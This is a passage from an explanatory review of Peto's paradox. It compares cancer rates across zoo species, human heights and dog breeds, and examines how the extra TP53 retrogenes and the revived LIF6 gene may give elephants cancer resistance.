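To see how much these disagreements came from differences in method, Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, applied one method to seven datasets from four of the earlier surveys. They modelled the counts of animals with and without tumours, allowed for shared ancestry, and analysed each animal group separately. Their Bayesian method gives a range of plausible values for each effect. The datasets overlap, because Compton and colleagues' collection includes the San Diego mammals and most of the same birds.

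Dujon and colleagues also tested whether the results depended on which species had many necropsies. They kept each species' observed prevalence but shuffled the necropsy counts among species, and repeated the analysis 50 times. A robust trend should appear in nearly every run.

| Dataset | Measure | Trend with body mass | Shuffled runs with a significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals, Compton and colleagues | Malignancy | Up | 84% |
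| Mammals, Boddy and colleagues | Malignancy | None | 0% |
| Mammals, Vincze and colleagues | Cancer deaths, simple share | Down | 90% |
| Mammals, Vincze and colleagues | Cancer deaths, allowing for living animals | Down | 60% |
| Birds, Compton and colleagues | Malignancy | None | 16% |
| Birds, Kapsetaki and colleagues | Malignancy | None | 24% |
| Reptiles, Compton and colleagues | Malignancy | None | 0% |
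| Amphibians, Compton and colleagues | Malignancy | Up | 100% |

The trend in amphibians appeared in every run, but its size varied so much that Dujon and colleagues do not consider it robust. In mammals, neither the upward trend in malignancy nor the downward trend in cancer deaths remained significant when they let the effect of mass depend on lifespan.

Butler and colleagues' evidence is weaker for birds than for mammals. They fitted one slope to both groups because the two slopes did not differ significantly. But their separate analysis suggests that the bird trend is too noisy to distinguish from either the mammal trend or zero. Their claim that larger birds get more cancer therefore rests partly on data from mammals.

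The conflict between the results for malignancy and cancer deaths in mammals is harder to explain. Dujon and colleagues suggest that a tumour may have to grow larger to kill a large animal, or that zoos may take better care of their large animals. Some of the difference comes from method, since Vincze and colleagues found no significant trend in the same deaths. Amy Boddy, who worked on several of the surveys, asked in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows that larger species do develop more cases of cancer* whether the extra cancers in large species affect their mortality. On present evidence they do not, at least in zoo mammals.

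### Species with unusually many or few tumours

Differences in neoplasia prevalence between species of similar size are much larger than the trend with size. In the survey by Compton and colleagues, 63% of ferrets had a neoplasm at death, as did 45% of hedgehogs. Lymphomas made up 45% of the ferret tumours. For opossums, the text of the preprint gives 56%, but its abstract and that of the journal version give 35%. Boddy and colleagues had earlier found neoplasia in 17 of 28 Virginia opossums (61%), which fits the higher figure better.

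At the other extreme, the survey gives upper limits of 1.3% for the common porpoise, 1.6% for the Rodrigues fruit bat and 0.4% for the black-footed penguin. Cancerworld's report on the survey lists all three among more than 90 species with no evidence of cancer. The true prevalence could be higher than these limits. If 1.3% means that pathologists found no tumour in about 77 porpoises, a true prevalence of up to about 4% would still fit the data.

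Even so, ferrets have at least 15 times as many tumours as porpoises, although porpoises are far larger. By comparison, the slope that Butler and colleagues found for malignancy implies about a fivefold rise between a 7 g mammal and a 3-tonne elephant. Compton and colleagues could explain only about 20% of the variation between species with all the traits they studied. A species' size is therefore a poor guide to its cancer risk, and researchers looking for natural defences may learn as much from a porpoise or a blackbuck as from an elephant. (Butler and colleagues found less malignancy than expected in the Asian elephant, but not exceptionally little.)

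### What captivity does to the numbers

Zoos can raise an animal's lifetime risk of cancer by keeping it alive longer. This probably affects small species most, because captivity lengthens short lives by a larger proportion than long ones. The higher cancer rates in small species would then make the trend with size look flatter. However, Compton and colleagues found that, except among amphibians, most animals with tumours had died before reaching their species' average lifespan.

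Captive animals also eat different food, exercise less and meet different microbes. Compton and colleagues point out that four of the species with the fewest tumours in their data, the grey squirrel, common dormouse, striped grass mouse and field vole, came from wild populations. London Zoo examines any animal it finds dead on its grounds, including wild ones. Cancer may be rarer in the wild, but wild rodents also tend to die young, and these data are not enough to separate the two effects.

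Inbreeding may also distort the results. Vincze and colleagues excluded domesticated species and their wild ancestors because domestication often involves inbreeding and is associated with more cancer. Compton and colleagues kept some of these species, including the ferret. Zoo populations of wild species can be inbred too, since many descend from few founders, and neither group adjusted for this.

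Vets can easily miss leukaemias, brain tumours and microscopic growths, and they may not send tissue to a pathologist if the cause of death is obvious. In Vincze and colleagues' data, large species were somewhat more likely than small ones to have post-mortem records. If zoos also examine large animals more thoroughly, they should find more cancer in them, so this bias would not explain why the trend with body size is so weak.

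The most serious gap in the data is among the largest species. The largest mammal in Vincze and colleagues' data weighs about 1.5 tonnes, and the median is 13 kg. In Compton and colleagues' survey, the largest mammal is an elephant of about 3.2 tonnes, the median is 7 kg, and the only whales are small ones, such as dolphins and porpoises. Nobody has anything like a representative set of autopsies for the blue whale, which is nearly 50 times heavier than that elephant. The surveys therefore cannot test the prediction for the largest whales, where it is most extreme.

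### The 2025 dispute

Butler and colleagues took the paradox to mean that body size and malignancy are unrelated, so they treated their upward slope as a refutation. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) replied in *Paradoxical indeed*, a letter to the same journal, that Peto had made a numerical prediction about how much more cancer large, long-lived animals should have. They called it paradoxical to reject Peto's paradox while accepting, as Butler and colleagues do, that large animals evolved better control over cell growth.

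The letter is right about Peto, but its signatories had helped to spread the other definition. Vincze and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the paradox "indicates the apparent lack of such an association" across species. Compton and colleagues called the size trend in their own survey "contrary to Peto's Paradox". Carlo Maley and Joshua Schiffman, who signed the letter, had also used that definition in a 2015 paper with Nunney. Butler and colleagues tested the version of the claim that much of the field had been using.

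The two groups also disagree about what earlier surveys found. Butler and colleagues wrote that no study had linked body size to malignancy. Maley objected, in the comments from Science Media Centre Spain, that the survey that supplied their data had found such a link, especially after controlling for gestation. According to the journal abstract, the link was apparent only with that control. The letter, however, overstates the evidence for a link. It cites four studies as showing a modest increase in tumours with size, but one of them, by Vincze and colleagues, found a slight and non-significant decrease. Another, by Abegglen and colleagues, found no correlation, according to Lynch.

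Simons estimates from a graph by Butler and colleagues that cancer prevalence rises from about 2.5% to about 7% as body mass increases about 3,000-fold (eight natural-log units). This agrees with the slope of 0.126, which gives a 2.7-fold rise over that range. If every cell carried the same risk, animals 3,000 times heavier than those with a 2.5% risk would have about 75 cancers each on average, and almost all of them would get cancer.

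Simons compares this with slopes of 0.65 and 2.9 points per tenfold increase in mass from the survey by Compton and colleagues. Both slopes are much smaller than predicted, but they measure different things, since the 2.9 in the 2023 preprint is for neoplasia, not malignancy.

Butler and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply to the letter, but they restated their finding in November 2025 in *Divergent evolutionary dynamics of benign and malignant tumors*. They report that both benign and malignant tumours become more common with body mass in birds and mammals, with slopes of 0.140 and 0.172 respectively. At the malignant slope, a species 1,000 times heavier than another would have 3.3 times as many malignancies. They neither cite the letter nor compare these increases with what equal risk per cell would predict. But they had already conceded the main point in their first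 paper, where they say that birds and mammals have grown larger without the increase in cancer expected for their size.

Compton, Boddy and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology*, then called the statistical model "deeply flawed". They argue that it lets body size add or subtract a fixed number of cancers regardless of how many animals the vets examined. But a Poisson regression normally adds up effects on the logarithm of the expected count, so each predictor multiplies the count, and a 34% increase is 34% whether there are 20 necropsies or 400. Compton and colleagues also report a reanalysis, but the results they give concern how fast lineages split into new species and changed in size, not body mass itself. The upward trend in mammals does not depend on this model, because Dujon and colleagues found it with a different one.

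### Which version of the paradox survives

Tumour rates in zoo mammals probably vary with species' body size. Two methods that model counts directly find an upward trend in the same large dataset, though the trend is fragile. The evidence for birds is too weak to draw a conclusion, and the trend for cancer deaths in mammals is flat or slightly downward. Dujon and colleagues consider the paradox still largely unresolved, because different samples of necropsies could have changed the direction of some trends.

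The claim that large species get far less cancer than expected from their cell numbers is much more secure, because it holds whichever of these trends is right. In the analysis by Butler and colleagues, a thousandfold increase in body mass goes with 2.4 times as many malignancies, and even the top of their interval is below five. Most large animals die without a malignancy, so the trend is not weak because nearly all of them already get cancer. Longer lives in captivity may inflate cancer in small species, but they do not explain the weak trend either, because large zoo animals still live many times longer than small ones, which makes the predicted gap bigger.

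The exact size of the shortfall is unknown. In a 2015 review, *Can Peto's paradox be used as the null hypothesis*, Ducasse and colleagues question several assumptions behind the prediction, including that every cell is equally likely to turn cancerous. Dujon and colleagues add that a proper comparison would need each species' number of cells, the number of times they divide, the chance of a mutation at each division, and the number of hits that each cancer requires. They still expect that such data would very likely show less cancer in large species than their cell numbers predict. The shortfall would disappear only if a thousandfold increase in body mass raised the number of cells at risk just two- or threefold, but a person's colon is estimated to have about 500 times as many crypts as a mouse's.

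## Size and cancer within one species, in people and dogs

Large species may have so little extra cancer because the number of cells matters less than the multistage model assumes, or because they protect each cell better. Comparing members of one species helps separate these explanations, because they inherit much the same defences. If cell number matters, tall people should get more cancer than short people, and large dogs more than small dogs of the same age.

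### Taller people get more cancer

Height predicts a person's number of cells better than weight does. Nunney explains in *The real war on cancer* that taller people generally have more cells, while fat gained in adulthood mostly makes existing cells bigger.

The largest study of height in British women is the Million Women Study, which recruited women invited for breast screening between 1996 and 2001. Green, Cairns and colleagues followed 1.3 million of them for a median of 9.4 years, during which 97,376 developed cancer (*Height and cancer incidence in the Million Women Study*, 2011). The risk of cancer was 16% higher for every extra 10 cm of height (95% confidence interval 14% to 17%). Women in the tallest group, who averaged 174 cm, had 37% more cancer than those in the shortest group, who averaged 153 cm.

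On average, taller women in the study were richer, drank more and had children later, all of which can affect cancer risk. Adjusting for these and other differences changed the result only from 1.14 to 1.16, and cancer risk rose with height by a similar amount among richer and poorer women.

Smoking was the one exception. For cancers that smoking can cause, 10 cm of height added 17% to the risk of women who had never smoked but 5% to that of current smokers. The smokers started from a much higher risk, so the extra height meant about 30 more cases per 100,000 women per year in each group.

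Green and colleagues then combined their result with ten other studies from Europe, North America, Asia and Australasia, and found a relative risk of cancer of 1.14 per 10 cm of height (1.15 in women and 1.10 in men). Among 22.8 million Korean adults, *Adult height in relation to risk of cancer* reports 28% more cancer in the tallest fifth than in the shortest. *Does insulin-like growth factor moderate the association between height and risk* reports a smaller effect in men, with 5 cm of height adding only 1–3% to risk, both for cancer overall and for the five sites significantly linked to height.

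### Does cell number explain the increase?

Healthy body weight grows roughly with the square of height, which is why the body mass index divides weight by height squared. If the number of cells at risk also grows with the square of height, a woman of 171 cm has 13% more of these cells than a woman of 161 cm. If tall people were exact enlargements of short ones, cell number would grow with the cube of height and the difference would be 20%. The 16% that Green and colleagues found lies between the two.

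Nunney made a more careful version of this comparison in 2018. Nunney (2024), in *The effect of body size and inbreeding on cancer mortality*, says it accurately predicted how much human cancer increases with height. According to *A growing link*, a 2019 commentary, the test supported cell number as the main cause of this increase for most cancers, but melanoma rose more steeply with height than cell number predicts.

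Melanoma also fits badly in the Million Women Study, where its risk rose by 32% per 10 cm of height. Even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, 24%, is above the 20% expected if taller women were exact enlargements of shorter ones. The increases for kidney cancer (29%), leukaemia (26%) and colon cancer (25%) were large too, but their intervals extend down to 20% or just below.

Other studies find a similarly uneven pattern. *The association between body height and cancer*, which covers 784,192 German outpatients, reports the strongest link for melanoma and no significant link for cancers of the lip, throat, urinary tract or respiratory organs. *Body height and the excess cancer risk in men* suggests that skin and blood cancers follow height consistently because tall people have more skin and blood, and so probably more stem cells in both. But skin area grows only with about the square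 of height, so extra skin alone cannot account for a 32% increase in melanoma, and something else must contribute, perhaps faster cell division.

### Growth signals and childhood

Tall people may also get more cancer because whatever made them tall raises their cancer risk in some way besides giving them more cells. Adult height depends on genes and on food and infections in the first 20 years or so of life. One possible cause of both height and cancer is insulin-like growth factor 1 (IGF-1), a hormone that drives growth in childhood. People with more of it in their blood have a higher risk of several cancers, and it could raise that risk by making cells divide more often. Green and colleagues considered both this explanation and cell number plausible, but could not distinguish between them with their data.

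Mendelian randomisation helps somewhat by comparing people who inherited different variants of genes that affect height. Genes are fixed at conception, so childhood poverty or a bad diet cannot have caused these genetic differences. *A growing link* reports that the variants that affect height are also associated with cancer risk, and that most of them are unrelated to IGF-1. Therefore, neither IGF-1 nor childhood conditions can be the only link between height and cancer.

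These studies do not prove that cell number is the cause, since a gene could increase height through a growth signal that also promotes tumours. The two explanations also overlap, because growth signals make people taller partly by giving them more cells. The best argument for cell number is that it predicts roughly the right increase in cancer risk, whereas the hormone explanation predicts no particular figure. Cell number probably accounts for most of the increase, with melanoma as the clearest exception.

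### Dog breeds

People vary too little in size for a demanding test of how size affects cancer risk, but dogs vary more than 35-fold, from a 2.1 kg Chihuahua to a 77 kg mastiff. Nunney (2024) used records of causes of death for 81 breeds from American veterinary hospitals, 68 from a survey of British owners, and 119 from the Finnish Kennel Club. In the American records, the share of deaths due to cancer ranged from 4% in the miniature pinscher to 55% in the Bernese mountain dog.

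Large dogs die younger than small ones, which gives them less time to get cancer. Nunney estimated a breed's lifespan in years as T = 13.3 − 0.08W, where W is its weight in kilograms, and fitted the multistage formula to the records with weight in place of cell number. The best overall fit was

cancer share of deaths = A × W × T^4

where A is a constant. The power of four suggests that many dog cancers need four hits. In the Finnish records five hits fitted slightly better, and in the 36 breeds common to all three sources three did, but neither difference was significant. Using Nunney's value of A for the 85 breeds with at least two estimates, the formula gives these figures:

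| Breed weight | Expected lifespan | Predicted cancer share of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 13.1 years | 5% |
| 10 kg | 12.5 years | 19% |
| 33 kg | 10.7 years | 33% |
| 50 kg | 9.3 years | 29% |
| 77 kg | 7.1 years | 16% |

The formula predicts the most cancer in breeds of about 33 kg, and six of the nine breeds with the highest cancer mortality weigh between 29 and 42 kg. The three breeds above 60 kg have lower cancer mortality. In this model, a 50 kg dog has five times the cancer risk of a 10 kg dog at the same age, but only about 1.5 times the lifetime risk because it lives a shorter life.

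da Silva (2026), in *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis*, reports a similar trend in modern breeds using the Finnish records. Cancer caused 17% of diagnosed deaths at 10 kg and 29% at 50 kg.

The fit leaves much of the variation between breeds unexplained, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.66. The ten terrier breeds with more than one estimate all had more cancer than predicted, by 55% on average, and the flat-coated retriever also had significantly more than predicted. Inbreeding did not explain these differences, because more inbred breeds lived shorter lives but did not have more cancer than their size predicts.

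### Have large breeds had too little time to adapt?

Breeders created most modern European breeds in the last 200 years. The adaptive lag hypothesis is that large breeds have a lot of cancer because their defences have not caught up with their new size. If so, breeds more than 500 years old should have less cancer and live longer than modern breeds of the same weight. They should also have smaller litters if stronger defences against cancer reduce reproduction.

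To test this, da Silva used genetic data to pick out seven ancient breeds, which had less than 20% modern European ancestry, and 104 modern breeds, which had at least 90%. The ancient breeds were the basenji, Tibetan mastiff, chow chow, dingo, New Guinea singing dog, jindo and Greenland sledge dog. At the same weight, they lived 1.29 years longer than modern breeds. They also had smaller litters, averaging 4.3 puppies at 10 kg and 6.9 at 50 kg, compared with 5.1 and 7.9 for modern breeds.

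Records of cancer deaths were available for only three of the seven: the basenji, Tibetan mastiff and chow chow. Among these three, cancer mortality fell with weight, whereas among modern breeds it rose, and the slopes differed significantly (p = 0.001). But a slope through three breeds depends heavily on the largest, the Tibetan mastiff, and the Finnish records include only 72 of that breed. da Silva considers the cancer data too sparse for a firm conclusion.

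The longer lives of the ancient breeds are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they seem, because the advantage is the same at every weight. A 10 kg breed is much smaller than the wolves it descends from, which weigh about half as much as people. It should therefore already have more than enough protection against cancer, and the breed's age should make no difference. Cancer is also too rare in small dogs to explain the gap in lifespan. It kills 17% of modern dogs at 10 kg, so preventing all those deaths would add 1.29 years to the average life only if each dog saved lived another 7.6 years.

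Ancient breeds may also live longer because they are less inbred. Nunney cites a finding that mixed-breed dogs live about 1.2 years longer than purebred dogs of similar size, almost the same as the advantage of ancient breeds. da Silva replies that there is no evidence that ancient breeds are less inbred, and that less inbreeding would not explain their smaller litters. The point about litters is fair, although breeders of modern dogs may have favoured mothers that had many puppies.

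Nunney doubts that large breeds are evolving better defences at all. Breeders usually choose young dogs, before most cancers appear, so dying of cancer later hardly affects how many puppies a dog leaves. Osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, causes 15–20% of deaths in Scottish deerhounds and is strongly heritable, so breeders could probably have reduced it by selective breeding, but vets diagnose 80% of cases after the age of seven, when breeders have usually already chosen their dogs.

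da Silva answers that cancer also kills many dogs of breeding age. Across 82 breeds, it causes 12% of deaths at age two and 34% at age six, not far below the peak of 41% at age ten. da Silva then calculated how many puppies a dog of a giant breed (over 45 kg) would have between the ages of two and six. The figure was 36.8, and it rose by 2.8 if the giant breed had the survival and litter sizes of a breed weighing 25–45 kg. This is an advantage of about 8%. In a breed with an effective population of 100 dogs, selection can outweigh chance if the advantage is more than about 0.5%.

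The 8% estimate is probably too high. The calculation attributes the whole difference in survival between giant and large breeds to cancer defences, and about a third of the gain comes from the large breeds' bigger litters at ages five and six. An advantage several times smaller could still matter, though. A more serious problem is the assumption that every surviving female breeds each year. In pedigree dogs, breeders decide which animals have puppies and how often, which favours Nunney's explanation.

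### Jumping genes and the short lives of large dogs

da Silva also suggests that cancer, together with the lag in defences, can explain why large breeds die younger. The figures do not support this. A 50 kg dog lives about 3.5 years less than a 10 kg dog. Since cancer causes 29% of deaths at 50 kg, it could account for the whole gap only if each dog that died of cancer would otherwise have lived another 12 years. Large dogs must be dying earlier of other causes too.

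Noah Snyder-Mackler and colleagues published a study in *Science* in October 2026 that may help to explain why. *Large dogs age more quickly than small dogs at a molecular level* (Serafinko, 2026) reports that they analysed 1,640 blood samples from 894 pet dogs for DNA methylation, chemical tags on DNA that help to control which genes are active. The pattern of tags changes with age, and it changed faster in large dogs. Dogs whose pattern looked old for their age were also more likely to die early.

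The difference was especially strong around transposable elements, or "jumping genes", which can copy themselves into new places in the genome. Methylation normally keeps them inactive. In *Larger dogs lose the DNA marks that keep 'jumping genes' quiet*, Charles (2026) reports that large dogs lost methylation from a common type, LINE1, about a third faster than small dogs, but adds that the study cannot show whether one causes the other.

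Active jumping genes can damage DNA, so they could also contribute to cancer. *Epigenetics, DNA damage, and aging* notes that LINE1 loses methylation in a similar pattern in normal ageing and cancer. A 2024 preprint of the dog study found that golden retrievers, which are prone to blood cancers, lose this methylation faster than other breeds. Its abstract appears in Fight Aging!'s *Evidence for Transposons to be Important in Differences in Dog Longevity*.

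Snyder-Mackler told Reuters that the study "does not replace" earlier explanations based on growth and cancer. That seems right for cancer. If large dogs acquired hits a third faster, a cancer that needs four hits would be about three times as common in them as their weight and lifespan predict. Nunney's formula fits large breeds without this increase, so faster loss of methylation probably does not raise the mutation rate by close to a third. The study matters more for lifespan, which is an input to Nunney's formula. It offers an alternative to da Silva's claim that cancer explains the short lives of large dogs, but it does not conflict with the claim that more cells mean more cancer.

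### Why the trend nearly disappears between species

Within a species, cancer risk rises roughly in proportion to the number of cells. In the Million Women Study, risk rose as height to the power of about 2.5. Among dogs, a model with risk proportional to weight fits well once lifespan is included, so a dog five times heavier than another of the same age has five times the cancer risk. The difference between species is much smaller. Butler and colleagues' slope for birds and mammals implies that a species five times heavier than another has only about 1.2 times as many malignancies.

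Nunney explains the difference by natural selection. When a whole species becomes larger over many generations, more of its members die of cancer before they finish reproducing. Those with better defences leave more offspring, until the defences become common. This has not happened to tall people, who draw their genes from the same population as short people. A child who inherits genes for height does not inherit better cancer defences along with them.

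In Nunney's model, selection reduces a cancer until it harms reproduction too little for selection to outweigh chance. This leaves large and small species with similar amounts of cancer during their reproductive years. Nunney's example compares people with wolves. People weigh twice as much and have a reproductive life about five times as long, so if cancer took four hits in both species, people would have 2 × 5^4, or 1,250, times as much of it. If people need five hits instead, the two species have equal amounts when a cell line's yearly chance of acquiring a given hit is about 1.6 in 100,000. With a mutation rate of one in a million per division, stem cells would have to divide every 23 days, which is realistic for human tissues. Nunney calls this a "hand waving" argument, but it shows that one extra hit could be enough to offset people's larger size and longer reproductive life.

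Tall people and large dogs do not share the cancer resistance of large species. This also counts against one reading of Peto's guess that cancer resistance accompanies the ability to grow large, namely that a large body automatically makes its cells more resistant. The protection of large species must therefore come from inherited differences between species.

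## Extra TP53 genes and the revived LIF6 gene in elephants

Elephants have the best-known candidate for such an inherited difference. An African elephant inherits about 20 copies of the TP53 gene from each parent, while a person inherits one from each. Elephant cells also self-destruct more readily than human cells after DNA damage. Several experiments link the extra copies to this response, but all the extra copies are incomplete and most may do nothing.

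### How often elephants get cancer

In *Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants* (2015), Abegglen, Caulin and colleagues estimated elephant cancer mortality from the Elephant Encyclopedia, an online database of captive elephants. Of the 644 African and Asian elephants whose deaths it describes, 20 (3.1%) died of cancer. Another 96 died of an unspecified disease or were put down for an unrecorded reason. Abegglen and colleagues assumed that cancer was as common among these as among the explained deaths, which raised the estimate to 4.8% (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 6.5%). They put human cancer mortality at 11% to 25%.

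Many of these elephants died too young to provide much evidence about cancer. About a third died before age 16, and only 43 reached 56. Among elephants that died at 36 or older, the same method gives a cancer share of about 6%, which is still low. But the cause of death is unspecified for 26 of the 43 oldest animals, so the figure for old elephants is largely a guess.

Tollis, Ferris and colleagues counted tumours instead of deaths in pathology records from 26 American zoos, and found a large difference between Asian and African bush elephants (*Elephant Genomes Reveal Accelerated Evolution in Mechanisms Underlying Disease Defenses*, 2021).

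| | African elephants | Asian elephants |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with records | 35 | 41 |
| Any neoplasia | 2 (6%) | 17 (41%) |
| Malignancy | 0 | 6 (15%) |

Of the tumours, 69% were benign. The most common kind was the uterine leiomyoma, a benign growth in the muscle of the womb, called a fibroid in women. It occurred in 17% of the Asian elephants, compared with 70–80% of women.

The difference in neoplasia is too large to be chance, but the difference in malignancy is borderline (p = 0.028 on one test and 0.053 on another). Finding no malignancy in 35 African elephants is compatible with a true prevalence of up to about 8%. The Asian figure of 15% is higher than the 9.8% average for mammals in the survey by Compton and colleagues. Asian elephants therefore have very little cancer only relative to their size. They have about 100 times as many cells as a person, and the lifetime risk of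 malignancy in people is about 40%.

### One complete gene and 19 shortened ones

Only one of the elephant's TP53 genes is complete. The rest are retrogenes, which form when an enzyme copies a gene's RNA message back into the genome. A retrogene usually lacks the promoter, the stretch of DNA that switches a gene on, so most never work.

Sulak, Fong and colleagues (2016), in *TP53 copy number expansion*, traced all 19 extra copies to a single retrogene in a common ancestor of elephants, hyraxes and manatees. Hyraxes and manatees still have one. In the elephant lineage, copying errors repeatedly duplicated a long stretch of DNA containing it. Sulak and colleagues found that 14 of the 19 could still encode a protein, but a short one of 79 to 210 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins), compared with 392 in full-length elephant p53. The short proteins lack the parts that p53 needs to enter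 the cell nucleus by itself, join into groups of four and bind DNA, so they probably cannot switch on p53's target genes.

Most of the copies also seem to be silent. Sulak and colleagues found signs of RNA from at least five, but only one was clearly active in every tissue they sampled. Its promoter came from a nearby transposable element. They also detected a protein of the size expected from this gene in skin cells from both elephant species, but not in hyrax cells.

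Abegglen and colleagues call this gene retrogene 9 and Sulak and colleagues call it retrogene 12, but its database identifier is the same in both papers. Sulak and colleagues' retrogene 9 is a different copy that cannot encode a protein. Most of the experiments on single retrogenes concern the one that Sulak and colleagues number 12.

The total of 19 is also approximate. Abegglen and colleagues could not find eight of the published retrogenes in their own elephant's DNA, and found seven sequences that were in neither database they checked. Tollis and colleagues estimated 19 to 23 TP53 copies in African bush elephants and 10 to 37 in Asian elephants. Some of this spread arises because near-identical sequences are hard to assemble, and some may be real variation between animals.

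### What happens when elephant DNA breaks

People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, who have only one working copy of TP53, often get cancer in childhood and several separate cancers over a lifetime. Elephants, by contrast, would have many working copies if their retrogenes worked like TP53.

Abegglen and colleagues compared white blood cells from ten patients with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, ten healthy people and one African elephant, whose cells they tested three times. They gave the cells 2 gray of radiation, which breaks DNA, and counted those in late apoptosis 18 hours later. After subtracting the deaths in untreated cells, they found late apoptosis in 2.7% of the patients' cells, 7.2% of the healthy people's and 14.6% of the elephant's. Doxorubicin, a cancer drug that damages DNA, triggered apoptosis in 25% of elephant cells and 8% of human cells. The elephant cells had no more DNA breaks than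 the human ones and repaired them at a similar speed, so they were more likely to die from the same damage. Cells from six Asian elephants also responded about twice as strongly as human cells, though the response weakened with age.

Abegglen and colleagues found that apoptosis was 2.6 times as high in people with two working copies of TP53 as in people with one, but only twice as high in elephants, which have 40 copies, as in people with two. This is not the proportional increase with copy number that they describe, and most of the extra copies must therefore add little or nothing. Even the doubling could have another cause, since elephants and people differ in many other genes.

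They also argue that doubling apoptosis is like halving the mutation rate. In Calabrese and Shibata's six-hit model, a 2.17-fold lower mutation rate would make up for having 100 times as many cells as a person. But the effect of apoptosis depends on how many damaged cells survive, and in the three-way comparison survival fell only from about 93% in healthy people to 85% in the elephant. Another of their counts, which included cells in early apoptosis and did not subtract background deaths, gives survival of about 74% in people and 46% in the elephant, a 1.6-fold difference. The extra apoptosis could still halve the mutation rate if it mainly kills cells with dangerous mutations, but the experiment did not test this.

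Comparing elephants only with people also cannot show which lineage changed. Sulak and colleagues added skin cells from the rock hyrax, the aardvark and the armadillo, which are more closely related to elephants than people are. Elephant cells generally raised p53 activity and started apoptosis at lower doses of DNA-damaging drugs than cells from any of these species did, which suggests that the sensitivity arose in the elephant lineage.

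They then tested whether the retrogenes were responsible by knocking them down in African elephant cells, using small RNA molecules that destroy the retrogenes' RNA but leave that of the normal TP53 gene alone. They measured p53 activity with a reporter gene that makes cells glow when p53 switches it on. Knocking down the retrogenes significantly reduced p53 activity in cells treated with two DNA-damaging drugs or ultraviolet light, but slightly increased it in undamaged cells. The retrogenes may therefore hold p53 back in healthy cells and strengthen it in damaged ones.

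*How elephants beat cancer*, a commentary on the study, describes the knockdown as showing that elephant cells need the retrogenes for their stronger apoptosis. This overstates the result, because the experiment measured p53 activity, not cell death. The commentary adds that other genes may also be involved.

In the reverse experiment, Sulak and colleagues put retrogene 12 into mouse cells. It greatly increased p53 activity after DNA damage and caused a modest but significant increase in apoptosis. They had rewritten the gene's DNA to suit mouse cells while keeping the protein the same, and the effect remained, which suggests that the protein causes it rather than the RNA.

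### How a shortened protein could help

In a healthy cell, a protein called MDM2 keeps p53 levels low by tagging p53 for destruction. When DNA breaks, other enzymes modify p53 so that MDM2 can no longer bind it. The p53 then builds up, joins into groups of four and switches on genes that stop cell division or start apoptosis.

Abegglen and colleagues suggested that the retrogene proteins act as decoys, binding MDM2 in place of p53 so that more p53 escapes destruction. They found that MDM2 did bind the protein from retrogene 12 in irradiated human cells. But Sulak and colleagues found no binding between the two, and neither did Preston, Rogers and colleagues in *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* (2023), which had Abegglen as senior author. The lack of binding makes sense because three amino acids of p53 fit into a pocket in MDM2, and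 a mutation in every elephant retrogene has replaced one of them. Preston and colleagues allow that a weak interaction might still exist.

Sulak and colleagues prefer a "guardian" model. MDM2 tags p53 efficiently only when four p53 proteins have joined together. If a retrogene protein pairs with a normal p53 protein, the group of four cannot form, and MDM2 does not tag the pair. The cell would then hold a reserve of p53 and could respond faster to damage. In human cells, the protein from retrogene 12 did bind to p53. The model also fits the knockdown result, since p53 in such pairs would be inactive in a healthy cell. But p53 must form groups of four to switch on genes, so the pairs would have to separate after damage, and nobody has shown that they do.

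Preston and colleagues found a third possibility, in which the retrogene protein kills cells without any help from p53. It involves the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and also contain a protein called cytochrome c. If cytochrome c leaks out, it activates caspases, enzymes that dismantle the cell. According to Preston and colleagues, the process runs as follows:

1. The protein from retrogene 12 binds to Tid1, a carrier protein that also takes p53 to the mitochondria.
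2. At the mitochondria it binds to Bax, a protein that can open pores in their outer membrane.
3. Cytochrome c escapes through the pores and activates the caspases.

They tested these steps in human cancer cells, mostly bone cancer cells from which they had deleted TP53. Reducing Tid1 greatly weakened the effect, as did anchoring the retrogene protein to the cell's outer surface. A drug that blocks caspases prevented the deaths. Colon cancer cells lacking both Bax and a related protein, Bak, also survived. The retrogene protein did not switch on any of the six p53 target genes they measured.

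The protein killed fewer cells than full-length elephant p53. Human p53 cut off at the same point was about as lethal as the elephant protein, so the front part of p53 seems to have already had this ability before elephants evolved their extra copies. The experiment also used human cells, which made the protein from an artificially introduced gene. Elephant skin, fat and placenta use this gene all the time without dying, so if its protein works the same way in elephants, something must stop it from killing cells until DNA breaks.

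### A dead gene that came back to life

Besides TP53, elephants have extra copies of the gene for leukaemia inhibitory factor (LIF), a signalling protein that can either suppress or promote tumours. Most mammals have one LIF gene. Vazquez, Sulak and colleagues (2017), in *A zombie LIF gene in elephants is up-regulated by TP53*, found between six and eleven extra copies in elephants, hyraxes and manatees. These copies lack the part that lets the normal protein leave the cell. They resemble a natural short form of LIF that stays inside the cell and can trigger apoptosis.

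Almost all the duplicates appear to be pseudogenes, or dead genes. Vincent Lynch, the study's senior author, told UChicago Medicine in *Zombie gene protects against cancer — in elephants* that genes duplicate all the time and some of the copies do not work. One elephant duplicate, LIF6, acquired a DNA sequence that acts as a switch when p53 binds to it. Doxorubicin raised LIF6 activity 8-fold in African elephant skin cells. Nutlin-3a, a drug that stops MDM2 from binding to p53, raised it 16-fold. When Vazquez and colleagues knocked down TP53, the increase almost disappeared. The same treatments did not activate the hyrax duplicates.

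The LIF6 protein moves to the mitochondria and makes them leak, much as the retrogene protein does. When Vazquez and colleagues put the gene into hamster cells, apoptosis rose 5.4-fold within a day. A caspase blocker prevented almost all of it, and the gene had no effect in mouse cells that lacked Bax and Bak.

These tests show that a large amount of LIF6 can kill a cell, but not that elephants rely on it. The knockdown in elephant cells is more relevant: doxorubicin and nutlin-3a each reduced the cells' viability by about 85%, and knocking down LIF6 lessened this loss by only 5–15%. LIF6 therefore contributes to the response, but most of the killing does not depend on it. The preprint also reports that nutlin-3a caused apoptosis in elephant skin cells, whereas Sulak and colleagues, from the same laboratory, had found that it did not. Sulak's group measured at 18 hours and Vazquez and colleagues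 at 24, which might explain the difference.

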